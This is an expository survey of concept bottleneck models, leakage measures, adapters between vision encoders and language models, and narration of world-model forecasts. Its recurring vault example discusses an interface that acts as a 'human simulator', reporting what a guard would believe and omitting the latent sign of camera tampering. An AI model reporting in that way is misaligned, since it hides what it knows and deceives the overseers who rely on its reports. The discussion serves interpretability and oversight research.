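Concept labels traditionally come from human annotators. The most popular dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photos of birds and 312 physical attributes, and 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed used it. Labelling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m, so few such datasets exist, and those that do have gaps. An attribute in CUB may be marked "not visible". In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, a finding may be marked "not mentioned", so it is unclear whether the finding was absent or the report's writer left it out.

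Concept labels can also come from a model that already connects images with text, which takes less work than labeling by hand. Label-free concept bottleneck models train a concept extractor to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept names. Vision-language-guided models (VLG-CBMs), introduced in 2024, use Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects matching a phrase. The boxes help filter out poor matches. Engineers can also crop the boxed regions and use them as extra training images, so the concept scores depend less on the background.

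A language model can also write the list of concepts if asked which features help to recognise each class. Debole and colleagues warn that some of its suggestions are irrelevant or not visible in a picture, but can still influence the label.

Debole and colleagues gave language-in-a-bottle, label-free and VLG-CBM models the concept lists of three annotated datasets, so that any difference from the human annotations came from the automatic supervision. That supervision sometimes differed considerably from the annotations, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted the right label from poor concepts, and label accuracy was only weakly related to concept quality. For example, a classifier can correctly label a celebrity as male by detecting a necktie that isn't there.

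Inaccurate concepts are at least easy to detect if someone has the true values. But a score can be accurate as a yes-or-no answer and still contain other information.

### One score, two facts

Suppose the vault's alarm should ring if the pedestal is empty or someone has tampered with the camera. The only named concept is "empty pedestal", and the four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

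| Pedestal | Camera | Score for "empty pedestal" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Normal | 0.1 | No |
| Diamond | Tampered with | 0.4 | Yes |
| Empty | Normal | 0.9 | Yes |
| Empty | Tampered with | 0.9 | Yes |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the concept prediction is correct in all four cases. But the label predictor can use a cut-off of 0.25 to ring the alarm correctly every time, which would be impossible from the true concept value alone. The difference between 0.1 and 0.4 carries information about the camera. This is called leakage, meaning information in a concept's score beyond the concept it is named for.

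Mutual information, written I(A; B), makes the amount precise. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about B disappear when A becomes known, so I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), where H is entropy. Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Write Cᵢ for the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ for its score, Cⱼ for another concept and Y for the label. Concept-task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

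and inter-concept leakage when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the vault, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the pedestal is empty removes 0.31 bits, while the score removes all 0.81, so the concept-task leakage is 0.5 bits. The true state of the pedestal provides no information about tampering, but the score provides 0.5 bits, which is inter-concept leakage.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a single measure instead,

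I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

the information that the scores add about the label once all the true concept values are known. For the vault this is again 0.5 bits. The measures come apart if the designer adds "tampered camera" to the list. The true concepts then determine the label completely, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure falls to zero, although the score for "empty pedestal" may still differ between a normal and a tampered camera. Their measure has an advantage in other cases. A score might lose some information about its own concept and gain an equal amount about something else, in which case a comparison of totals would show no leakage.

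None of these quantities is easy to compute for a real model with many continuous scores. Makonnen and colleagues estimate theirs by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true concepts plus the scores, and comparing their losses. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but a few came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

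### Irrelevant concepts that predict the label

In early demonstrations, researchers chose concepts that should have been useless and found that the label predictor did well anyway. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Mahinpei and colleagues from 2021. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test data, so both concepts were always false. The model was still right about 69 percent of the time, when it should have been able only to guess.

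Lockhart and colleagues reproduced the effect with points on a plane. The points form four clusters stacked roughly from bottom to top. The concept separates the two lower clusters from the two upper ones, and the label alternates from one cluster to the next, so knowing a point's concept doesn't help predict its label. A small network learned to predict the concept, and a simple classifier then predicted each point's label from the three training points with the closest concept scores. The classifier's accuracy was 0.856, but it fell to 0.495 when the team rounded the scores to zero or one.

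The network separates the lower clusters from the upper ones by drawing a line between them, and its score rises with a point's distance above that line. Points in the outermost clusters therefore get more extreme scores than points in the inner ones, and the pattern of scores reveals which cluster a point belongs to. This information comes from the arrangement of the data, not from a label loss, so leakage can occur even when nothing in the encoder's training rewards it.

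Joint training rewards a model for putting extra information into its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts and a label that is true if either concept is, the same rule as in the vault alarm. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

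Rounding the scores removes most of the leakage, and Parisini and colleagues define a model with independent training and rounded scores as free of it. Rounding after other kinds of training is less safe. Makonnen and colleagues cite a finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that rounded concepts still leak, though less. Encoder errors could be one cause. If the vault's encoder wrongly reported an empty pedestal whenever someone tampered with the camera, a label predictor trained on those reports could use the mistakes.

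Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for every point with one of the labels, so an uncertain score was legitimate evidence for that label. A model with rounded scores reached an accuracy of only 0.519. They then ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each score, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 0.952 on this dataset but stayed near chance, at 0.497, on the four clusters.

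### How little the names can matter

If the scores contain enough extra information, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with a synthetic task in which models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types. A known rule based on body parts such as the head, feet and knees determines the type. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors computed from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent". Before any correction, this model reached 84.2 percent accuracy with seven concepts from the rule and 83.8 percent with twelve single words that CLIP had ranked highly. The gap was larger between two simpler models, with 84.5 percent for a standard bottleneck on the rule's concepts and 74.2 percent for a label-free one on the CLIP words.

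A little algebra shows why even random words could serve. Suppose that the concept scores are a linear function of a frozen feature vector, s = Az, and that A is a square table with independent rows. Then z = A⁻¹s, and any linear classifier on the features can be rewritten as one on the scores:

w · z = (wA⁻¹) · s.

A bottleneck with as many independent scores as the features have dimensions doesn't restrict a linear label predictor, whatever the scores are called.

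One remedy is to limit the number of effective concepts, meaning those with a non-zero weight for a given class. Label-free models and VLG-CBMs include penalties that push many of the weights to zero. A class that depends on five scores cannot draw on everything in z, and a person can read five names more easily than five hundred. But this limits only how many scores the label predictor uses, not what each one contains, and with Lockhart and colleagues' clusters, one leaky score was enough.

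Skirzyński and colleagues use interventions to test whether a model relies on leakage. They replace some of its concept scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, so a model that used only those answers should give the same label. For the label-free model with the CLIP words, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5.2 points, the same as when the researchers supplied the true values. With concepts written by a language model, it fell by 7.8 points in both cases. The model had therefore been relying on finer differences between scores. Some of the loss may instead occur because the intervention sets each replaced score to an extreme value from the training data, and combinations of extreme values may be unfamiliar to the label predictor.

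The same team compared human and automatic concept labels on real photos of 25 species from CUB and of the skin lesions in Derm7pt. The table gives label accuracy.

| Dataset and source of concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |

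In the CUB results, which come from a single training run, the label-free model is by far the more accurate bird classifier, but it loses almost half its accuracy when someone replaces all its concept values with the correct ones. Its accuracy therefore did not come from the list of attributes it displayed.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards each component of the bottleneck for containing everything needed to predict its concept, but nothing in the objective penalises it for containing more. A component could even encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

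This also undermines interventions. To set a concept to "present", an engineer has to know what value the component would take if the concept were present, but that value also depends on other things in the input. Inverting the sigmoid doesn't give a usable value either, because the sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only at minus and plus infinity. Engineers usually substitute the 5th and 95th percentiles of the component's values in the data, which overwrites any other information the component contained.

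Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and displays the tumour's grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Joint training may lead the model to store signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

Almudévar and colleagues propose minimal concept bottleneck models, which add a third loss that makes each component predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this loss reduces to the squared distance between the component and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It therefore pulls all inputs with the same concept value towards the same point. In the vault example, this would pull the scores 0.1 and 0.4 together, removing the alarm's only information about the camera.

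That loss of useful information motivates the opposite view. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal features omits scales, a model that uses only the listed features can't recognise reptiles well. A list is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. When the list is incomplete, an accurate model has to use information from the input beyond the listed concepts.

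Few tasks have rules that supply a complete list of concepts, but a bottleneck can be very useful for those that do. A Sudoku board, for example, is valid if its 27 rows, columns and blocks each contain every digit once. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check pictures of boards and to abstain when unsure, aiming to be right on 99 percent of the boards they judged. A concept bottleneck model with these 27 concepts judged 80 percent of clearly legible boards without help, while an ordinary network judged under 3 percent.

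For incomplete lists, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to permit what he calls benign leakage. The representation of each concept should divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Two conditions apply:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C) and I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means all concepts except the i-th. The first condition requires the remainders to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second requires the changeable part to contribute what the true concept would. In the cancer example, the signs of spread would belong in the remainder, where correcting the grade could not remove them.

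To encourage this, he adds a loss on the label predicted when every concept is set to its true value. He tested a hybrid model on CUB with only 22 named concepts and 500 extra unnamed numbers. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the hybrid's labels. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted items, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. Without the added loss, they shared only 2.0.

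Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nobody has shown the leaky model to be less interpretable by the usual measures, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. This is a good argument for using such a model, and it disproves the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. He acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing.

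The case for treating the concepts as an account of the decision is weaker. The overlap covers only the five largest weights and leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers. The accuracy gap implies that the hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the test photos where the non-leaky model was wrong, and the named concepts don't explain that advantage. A user who wants the right species may not mind, but the unnamed numbers may be the most interesting part for someone trying to learn what a model represents. An interface with a separate remainder has one clear advantage over a leaky score, which is that it shows openly that the names are incomplete.

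### Low leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage in four kinds of model on the robot task, using Parisini and colleagues' two measures. Their concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test data, to imitate annotators who had not seen every variety. The figures come from one training run.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
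|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from its encoding of the image, not from its concept scores. The concept scores therefore don't need to contain extra information about the label, which is why the model's leakage score looks almost perfect. After a correction, the model predicts from the concepts instead. With concepts taken from the rule, its accuracy was 87.3 percent before any correction, 85.0 percent after the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot, and 91.0 percent after they corrected all of them. A leakage score means little until someone has checked that the model uses its concepts at all.

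The concept embedding model had a different problem. Its embeddings contained information that its named concepts did not capture and its label predictor made little use of. A probe trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones 99 percent of the time, although no concept on the list applied to those feet. But the label predictor had learned from familiar feet, and probes trained on familiar feet were only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

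A bottleneck can make a decision depend on a score without making the score's name accurate. In the vault, the alarm depends entirely on the score for "empty pedestal", and changing that score would confirm this. If a guard hears the alarm, sees a diamond on the screen and corrects the score from 0.4 to 0, the alarm stops. This removes the only sign that someone has tampered with the camera.

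## Connecting the model to a language model

A concept bottleneck can only report on the concepts in its list. To ask a predictor any question and get a sentence back, engineers usually connect it to a language model with an adapter, a small trained module that converts the predictor's features into input vectors for the language model.

This is possible because a language model doesn't compute with words. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each token in a table, and uses only the vectors from then on. An engineer can therefore put other vectors in front of the text, provided they have the right length. Suppose that the predictor computes the vectors z₁ to z_N for the N patches of an image. The simplest adapter is one linear layer, which turns each of them into

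eᵢ = Wzᵢ + b.

The language model receives e₁ to e_N, followed by the vectors for the question, and generates an answer one token at a time. The vectors eᵢ don't normally match any word in the table, and researchers call them soft prompts. An engineer could also feed in features that a world model forecasts, as the next section describes.

Training usually starts with captioned images. For a caption with the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

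L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | e₁, …, e_N, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the correct token, based on the image vectors and the caption so far. Training can lower this loss by adjusting W and b alone, without changing the language model.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, built one such system from an image encoder called BEIT-Large and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It has these shapes:

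| Part | Shape |
|---|---|
| BEIT's features for one image | 196 patches × 1,024 numbers |
| Adapter weights W | 4,096 × 1,024 |
| Adapter offsets b | 4,096 |
| Input vectors for GPT-J | 196 vectors × 4,096 numbers |

The adapter has about 4.2 million parameters (4,194,304 weights and 4,096 offsets). GPT-J has more than a thousand times as many. The adapter applies the same weights to all 196 patches, so a larger image would lengthen the input without making the adapter bigger.

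An adapter of this shape can pass on BEIT's features without losing information, because it maps 1,024 dimensions to 4,096. In the toy version of the vault, the best fit to CLIP's feature dropped t, the sign of tampering. An adapter might well pass t on to the language model, but if no training caption mentions tampering, the loss doesn't reward the system for reporting t.

### What to train

Engineers can train the adapter alone, the adapter and the language model, or the whole system. Their choice affects whose knowledge an answer can draw on.

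| Parts trained | What an answer can draw on |
|---|---|
| Adapter | The predictor's original features, and what the language model learned from text |
| Adapter and language model | The same, plus what the language model learns from the new captions and questions, including ways to work out facts from the features |
| Adapter, language model and predictor | All of this, plus features that the predictor develops in order to answer the training questions |

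If the predictor stays frozen, everything in the answer that depends on the particular image has to come from the predictor's original features. But a language model trained on those features may, like a very large probe, compute some facts itself, so the answer doesn't show that the predictor had already computed them.

Training the predictor as well can teach it new facts, just as a concept loss can. Assran and colleagues tried V-JEPA 2 both with a frozen encoder and with further training. They note that freezing the encoder makes the quality of its features easier to judge, while further training improves overall performance.

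The encoder can also get worse. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined LLaVA-OneVision, whose makers had trained its image encoder, SigLIP, along with the other parts. The original SigLIP scored higher than the retrained encoder on all six of their tests. On one, which involved marking the region of a photo that belongs to a named class, the original scored 59.1 and the retrained encoder 51.1. But they measured the retrained encoder's features after the adapter, so the adapter may have caused some of the loss.

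### Encoders trained with and without language

Merullo and colleagues wanted to know how similar the representations of vision models and language models are. They froze the encoder and GPT-J and trained only a linear adapter between them on about three million captioned images. If a linear map was enough for GPT-J to describe pictures, the two models probably organised at least some concepts in a similar way.

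The experiment compared three image encoders. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of images, without labels. NFRN50 learned to sort photos into named classes, and CLIP learned from captions. CIDEr-D, the caption score in the table, is higher when a generated caption shares informative words with the captions people wrote for the same photo. GPT-J received four worked examples before answering the questions.

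| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | – | – | 37.0% | – |
| NFRN50, untrained | None | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NFRN50 | Class names | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

BEIT's captions were far better than those from an untrained network, so a linear map can carry some content from a model trained without language to a model trained only on text. But the captions rarely named the right animal. The wrong animals they named were about as close to the right ones, in a standard hierarchy of word meanings, as the wrong animals in CLIP's captions were. BEIT's features seem to have given GPT-J enough information to tell roughly what kind of thing was in the picture, but not to identify it.

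This could be a failure of the adapter or of the encoder. Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders and found that BEIT usually represented fine distinctions less well than the other two, so at least part of the failure comes from BEIT itself. When they used a version of BEIT further trained on class names, the caption score rose to 51.0.

The question-answering scores are less informative. GPT-J got 37.0 percent right without a picture, and CLIP's features added only about three points. BEIT's features made the answers worse. Captions can also contain details that didn't come from the encoder, a problem Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". Once GPT-J has generated "the beach", it may add that someone is building a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text.

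### V-JEPA 2 with a language model

Assran and colleagues built a system that answers questions about video by connecting a language model to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without language. As far as they know, they were the first to use such an encoder this way. Their work challenged a common view, consistent with BEIT's results, that an encoder needs language in its own training to work well with a language model.

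They first trained only the adapter, a small neural network, on image captions. They then trained the full system on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions about videos. In a controlled comparison, they connected four different encoders to the same language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using the same 18 million samples of images and videos with text, and kept each encoder frozen throughout training. The average below covers seven tests, including MVP, which uses pairs of minimally different videos.

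| Encoder | Language in its training | Average | MVP | PerceptionTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 45.7 | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 48.1 | 26.2 | 72.4 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 49.1 | 26.7 | 72.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | No | 52.3 | 31.1 | 72.0 |

V-JEPA 2 did best on every test except PerceptionTest, where it was slightly behind SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. This is good evidence that an encoder can work well without language in its own training, but weaker evidence that leaving language out helps, because DINOv2 was also trained without language and came last. Unlike V-JEPA 2, the other three encoders process each video frame separately, which is a handicap on questions about motion and order. The encoders also differed in image resolution.

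When the researchers trained V-JEPA 2 along with the rest of the system, the average score rose from 52.3 to 54.4 and the PerceptionTest score from 72.0 to 77.7, while the TemporalBench score fell by a point. The gains are useful in a product, but they aren't evidence of what V-JEPA 2 had learned from video alone.

For the final system, Assran and colleagues used all 88.5 million of their samples and switched the language model to Llama 3.1 8B. The adapter passed on 288 vectors per frame, so a 32-frame clip would fill 9,216 positions in the input before the question. The new system averaged 59.5, compared with 56.7 for PerceptionLM, the best earlier system of its size. The new system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 44.5 on MVP, but scored lower than PerceptionLM on TVBench and MVBench.

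The encoder learned without language, but the system that produces the sentences includes a language model and was trained on tens of millions of samples with text. Those samples influence which facts the system mentions. How to choose the samples is covered in a later section.

### When the encoder does better than the answer

The comparison of V-JEPA 2 with other encoders ranks them by the whole system's answers. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to treat such a ranking as a measure of what the encoders represent. They studied four image encoders, each connected to the language model Vicuna by an adapter, with the encoder and Vicuna frozen. They compared each system's answers with a direct readout of its encoder on six tasks that need no specialist knowledge.

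Three of the tasks involve matching points. One picture has a marked point, a second has four points labelled A to D, and the task is to pick the one that matches. The match may be the same part of a different animal, a part with the same function, or the same spot in another photo of the scene. The direct readout picks the label whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity to the marked patch's vector. The other tasks are to say which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two pictures shares a painting's style, and which of three or four images shows a different object from the rest. Only the depth readout needed training. The table gives the results for DINOv2. "Blank image" means that the system received the question with an empty picture.

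| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | System's answer | Answer with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object part | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Same spot in the scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The direct readout performed better in all 24 combinations of encoder and task. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the system built on it never gave the best answers. The answers also followed much the same pattern with and without a picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar result for visual illusions, where many of the systems tested gave the same answer after the picture had changed.

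Fu and colleagues looked for where the information gets lost. Their readouts worked about as well on the adapter's output and in most layers of the language model as on the encoder, although some scores fell sharply in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the question helped only a little. They then trained the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, so the bottleneck is likely how the language model uses the features.

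The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined system. The researchers tell the direct readout which patches to compare, whereas the system has to find the marked points in the picture and match each one to its letter. If it fails at this, it will answer wrongly however well it uses the rest of the picture. *DepthLM* supports this concern for depth questions. It identifies two bottlenecks, referring to particular pixels and handling differences between cameras. It reports that a model trained on depth labels written as text, with both problems addressed, is about as accurate as specialised vision models. The gap that Fu and colleagues found is real for the systems they tested, but better training can close at least part of it.

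Liu and colleagues compared readouts with answers question by question. They looked at the value vectors that a language model computes for each image position in every layer. When the model processes a word, it takes a weighted mixture of these vectors, which is how image information gets into the answer. The image comes before the question in the input, so its value vectors don't depend on the question.

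Their probes gave good results. On matching object parts between photos, the best value vectors scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the adapter's output and 41.6 for the original SigLIP. The figure of 46.1 is the highest among all layers and attention heads, though, and picking the best of so many candidates makes a score look somewhat better than it is. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues also report how often the readout and the answer were right or wrong together, which gives the following totals:

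| Task | Readout right | Answer right | Readout right but answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object part | 41.0% | 36.0% | 7.5% |
| Art style | 81.1% | 53.8% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 91.1% | 79.3% | 18.5% |

They conclude that in a third of the art-style questions the right information was present but did not reach the answer. That is probably too high, because some of the readout's correct answers must be luck. The system got 46.2 percent of the questions wrong. Each question had two options, so a coin toss would be right on half of those, or about 23 percent of all questions. The readout was right on well over half of them, or 33.3 percent of all questions.

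*Seeing but Not Believing*, a study of several families of these systems, also found that the deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that part improved accuracy without further training.

Text can also change how the language model represents a picture. Liu and colleagues placed a sentence before some driving photos, correctly describing them as taken at night on a highway. This raised the score for marking regions from the value vectors from 63.4 to 68.2. A false description, daytime in a city street, lowered the score from 63.4 to 62.1. A probe inside the language model may therefore pick up information from the text rather than the predictor.

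### What training on pictures does for text

A language model might also learn something general from pictures and use it when there is no picture. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A Failure of Imagination* with short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order. The task was to count each kind of shape, either from the finished drawing or from the coordinates in the code. They compared two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with the versions their developers had trained to take images.

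The versions trained on images did much better with the drawing than with the code, where they did no better than the text-only originals. A third system, LLaVA, failed at both, with 6 percent correct on drawings and 7 percent on code, compared with 9 percent for its text-only original, so Singh and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. They also trained linear probes on the language models' internal vectors for the code to recover the number of rectangles or trapeziums, which ranged from zero to eight. These probes did better than probes trained on a randomly initialised language model, but worked about equally well on the versions with and without image training.

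A model can learn the missing ability. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen 2.5-VL to compute, from the code alone, the internal vectors that the original computes from the drawing. They never gave it the counts. The copy became better at counting shapes from code, even for drawings with more shapes than any it had trained on.

This experiment suggests that ordinary training on questions about pictures teaches a language model to use image vectors when they are there and changes little else. If such a system doesn't use the image vectors, its answer rests mostly on what it learned from text. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an encoder's knowledge reaches an answer, because the encoder isn't used when the input is code. The evidence also comes from one artificial task, so other kinds of visual knowledge might transfer better.

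### When the language model makes up for the encoder

In other cases, a language model gets more information out of a picture than the encoder made expressible in words. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using LLaVA and two related systems, all of which use CLIP's image encoder. They tested whether the systems could identify a part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear, at its location in the picture, using 2,840 such regions in 567 images.

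They don't ask the system a question. Instead, they take the language model's internal vector at an image position and convert it into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model were about to output a word there. The score depends on the rank r of the right word among the |V| tokens:

score = 1 − log r / log |V|.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, first place scores 1 and eighth place about 0.8. The systems averaged 0.8 or more.

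A patch of fur is hard to recognise as an ear without the rest of the cat. Both the encoder and the language model can supply this context, because each lets positions take in information from one another. Takishita and colleagues blocked this exchange between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model hardly lowered the scores, so CLIP's features normally contain the answer already. Blocking it in both lowered them a lot. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores largely recovered as the vectors passed through the language model.

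With the largest language model, which had 13 billion parameters, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference. Blocking more layers did lasting damage, and smaller language models recovered less. Language models seem unable to replace some of the early visual processing.

These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues. Object parts have common names, and a language model has learned from text which parts go together. It has learned much less from text about which of four labelled points matches another. When the task is about object parts, the language model may therefore add a lot of its own knowledge, which makes the encoder look better than it is. When the task is to match points, it may fail to use much of the encoder's information, which makes the encoder look worse than it is.

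Compensation helps someone who only wants correct answers, but it makes it harder to tell what the predictor represents, even if the predictor is frozen. Suppose an encoder represents fur, a pointed outline and a cat's face nearby, and the language model combines them into "ear". The answer is correct, and all the visual evidence for it came from the encoder, but the encoder never represented an ear. A person who read the answer as a report of the encoder's latent state would be mistaken.

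In the vault, the same ability could make the interface a better human simulator. A language model that can interpret a sparkle, a familiar shape and a pedestal together will conclude that the diamond is there, as a guard watching the screen would, without using the part of the latent state that represents the tampering. A stronger language model will get more answers right when the camera feed is genuine, but a faked feed can still mislead it.

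## Reading out what a world model or image generator is about to produce

When an adapter passes a photograph's features to a language model, the language model describes a scene that a camera has already recorded. Some predictors also compute states for things that don't exist yet. A world model forecasts what will happen if a robot closes its gripper, and an image generator partway through generation holds a picture that still looks like static.

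Such predicted states are harder to put into words. If the forecast is wrong, an accurate report of it is a false statement about the world. Suitable training text is also harder to get, because people can describe an outcome only after it has happened, and their descriptions may not match the forecast.

A correct sentence about the outcome is also better evidence, because the language model has no picture of the outcome to interpret. It needs either the predictor's forecast or a good guess from the starting conditions. Experimenters can measure how accurate guessing is by giving a model only the opening scene, the planned actions or the prompt. But many of these predictors include a decoder that turns the state into a preview image, and a human simulator could in effect reconstruct the preview and describe that. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the interface reports something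 the preview doesn't show.

### Narrating a robot's plans before it moves

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built an interface of this kind for a robot arm. Their system, FOREWARN, starts from a control policy that learned each task from 100 human demonstrations. The policy can often produce a good movement but doesn't reliably choose it, so FOREWARN describes several candidate movements in words and picks one before the arm moves.

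For each decision, the policy proposes 100 plans, and a clustering step reduces them to six. DreamerV3, a world model, encodes the current camera images and arm position as a state zₜ. It then forecasts the effect of a plan's actions one at a time,

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ),

and uses each predicted state to compute the next. No new images enter during these 64 steps. The system keeps every fourth state, and a linear layer turns each of the remaining 16 into one input vector for the language model Llama-3.2-11B, in place of the vectors from Llama's own image encoder. Llama generates a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". It then receives the sentences for all six plans along with the task description, and chooses a plan. The SmartVault works in much the same way, except that people there judge predicted footage, whereas here a language model judges a description of predicted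 states.

Wu and colleagues trained the world model on 300 recordings per task, including failed attempts. Training favored states that predict the next state well and that a decoder can turn back into camera images. The team then froze the world model and wrote narrations of the same recordings by hand. They used these narrations to train the linear layer and weights added to Llama, equal to about 0.27 percent of its parameters.

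They tested the narrations on two tasks, lifting a cup by its handle or rim and lifting a bag of chips by its edge or middle. They themselves judged whether each narration matched what the robot actually did.

| Language model | Trained on the narrations | Input | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (FOREWARN) | Yes | Predicted states | 87% | 75% |
| Llama | Yes | States encoded from the real outcome | 92% | 77% |
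| Llama | Yes | Current images and action numbers | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | No | Pictures decoded from predicted states | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | No | Pictures of the real outcome | 61% | 43% |

The most informative comparison is with the version of Llama that was given action numbers. It learned from the same narrations and received the opening scene, but it had to work out the consequences of each movement itself, and it was right little more than a third of the time. Guessing from the starting conditions therefore doesn't explain FOREWARN's accuracy. The two versions also differed in some training settings, including numerical precision and learning rate, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 39 to 50 points.

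The comparison with decoded pictures is much weaker. GPT-4o had no training on the narrations and struggled even with pictures of the real outcome, so the gap between 36 and 87 percent mixes the effects of input and training. None of the tests separates what the states contain from what the decoded pictures show. To separate them, Wu and colleagues would have had to train Llama on the decoded pictures with the same narrations.

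Two results suggest that the states may contain more information than the decoded pictures. On the cup task, GPT-4o lost 25 points when given decoded forecasts instead of real pictures, while Llama lost 5 points when given predicted states instead of states encoded from the real outcome. The world model's forecasting errors affect both models, so most of GPT-4o's loss probably comes from the pictures, which are only 64 pixels wide. In a separate analysis, the team rated the world model as right in 80 percent of the cup runs and the narrations in 90 percent. If they judged the world model by its decoded pictures and used the same 20 runs for both ratings, at least two narrations were right when the picture was wrong. Two cases could easily be luck, and on the bag task the narrations did slightly worse than the world model, at 70 against 75 percent.

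Another possible explanation is how the team wrote the narrations. Suppose the world model forecasts a firm grip on the handle, but in the recording the robot knocks the cup over. The annotator describes the recording, so training teaches Llama to say the cup falls when the state represents a grip. After enough such examples, Llama could learn to correct the world model's habitual mistakes, which would make the robot more successful but the narrations less faithful to the forecast. The effect is probably small in FOREWARN, since the world model learned from the same recordings and should forecast them well. But accuracy scores can't detect this effect, because they also compare the narrations with what really happened.

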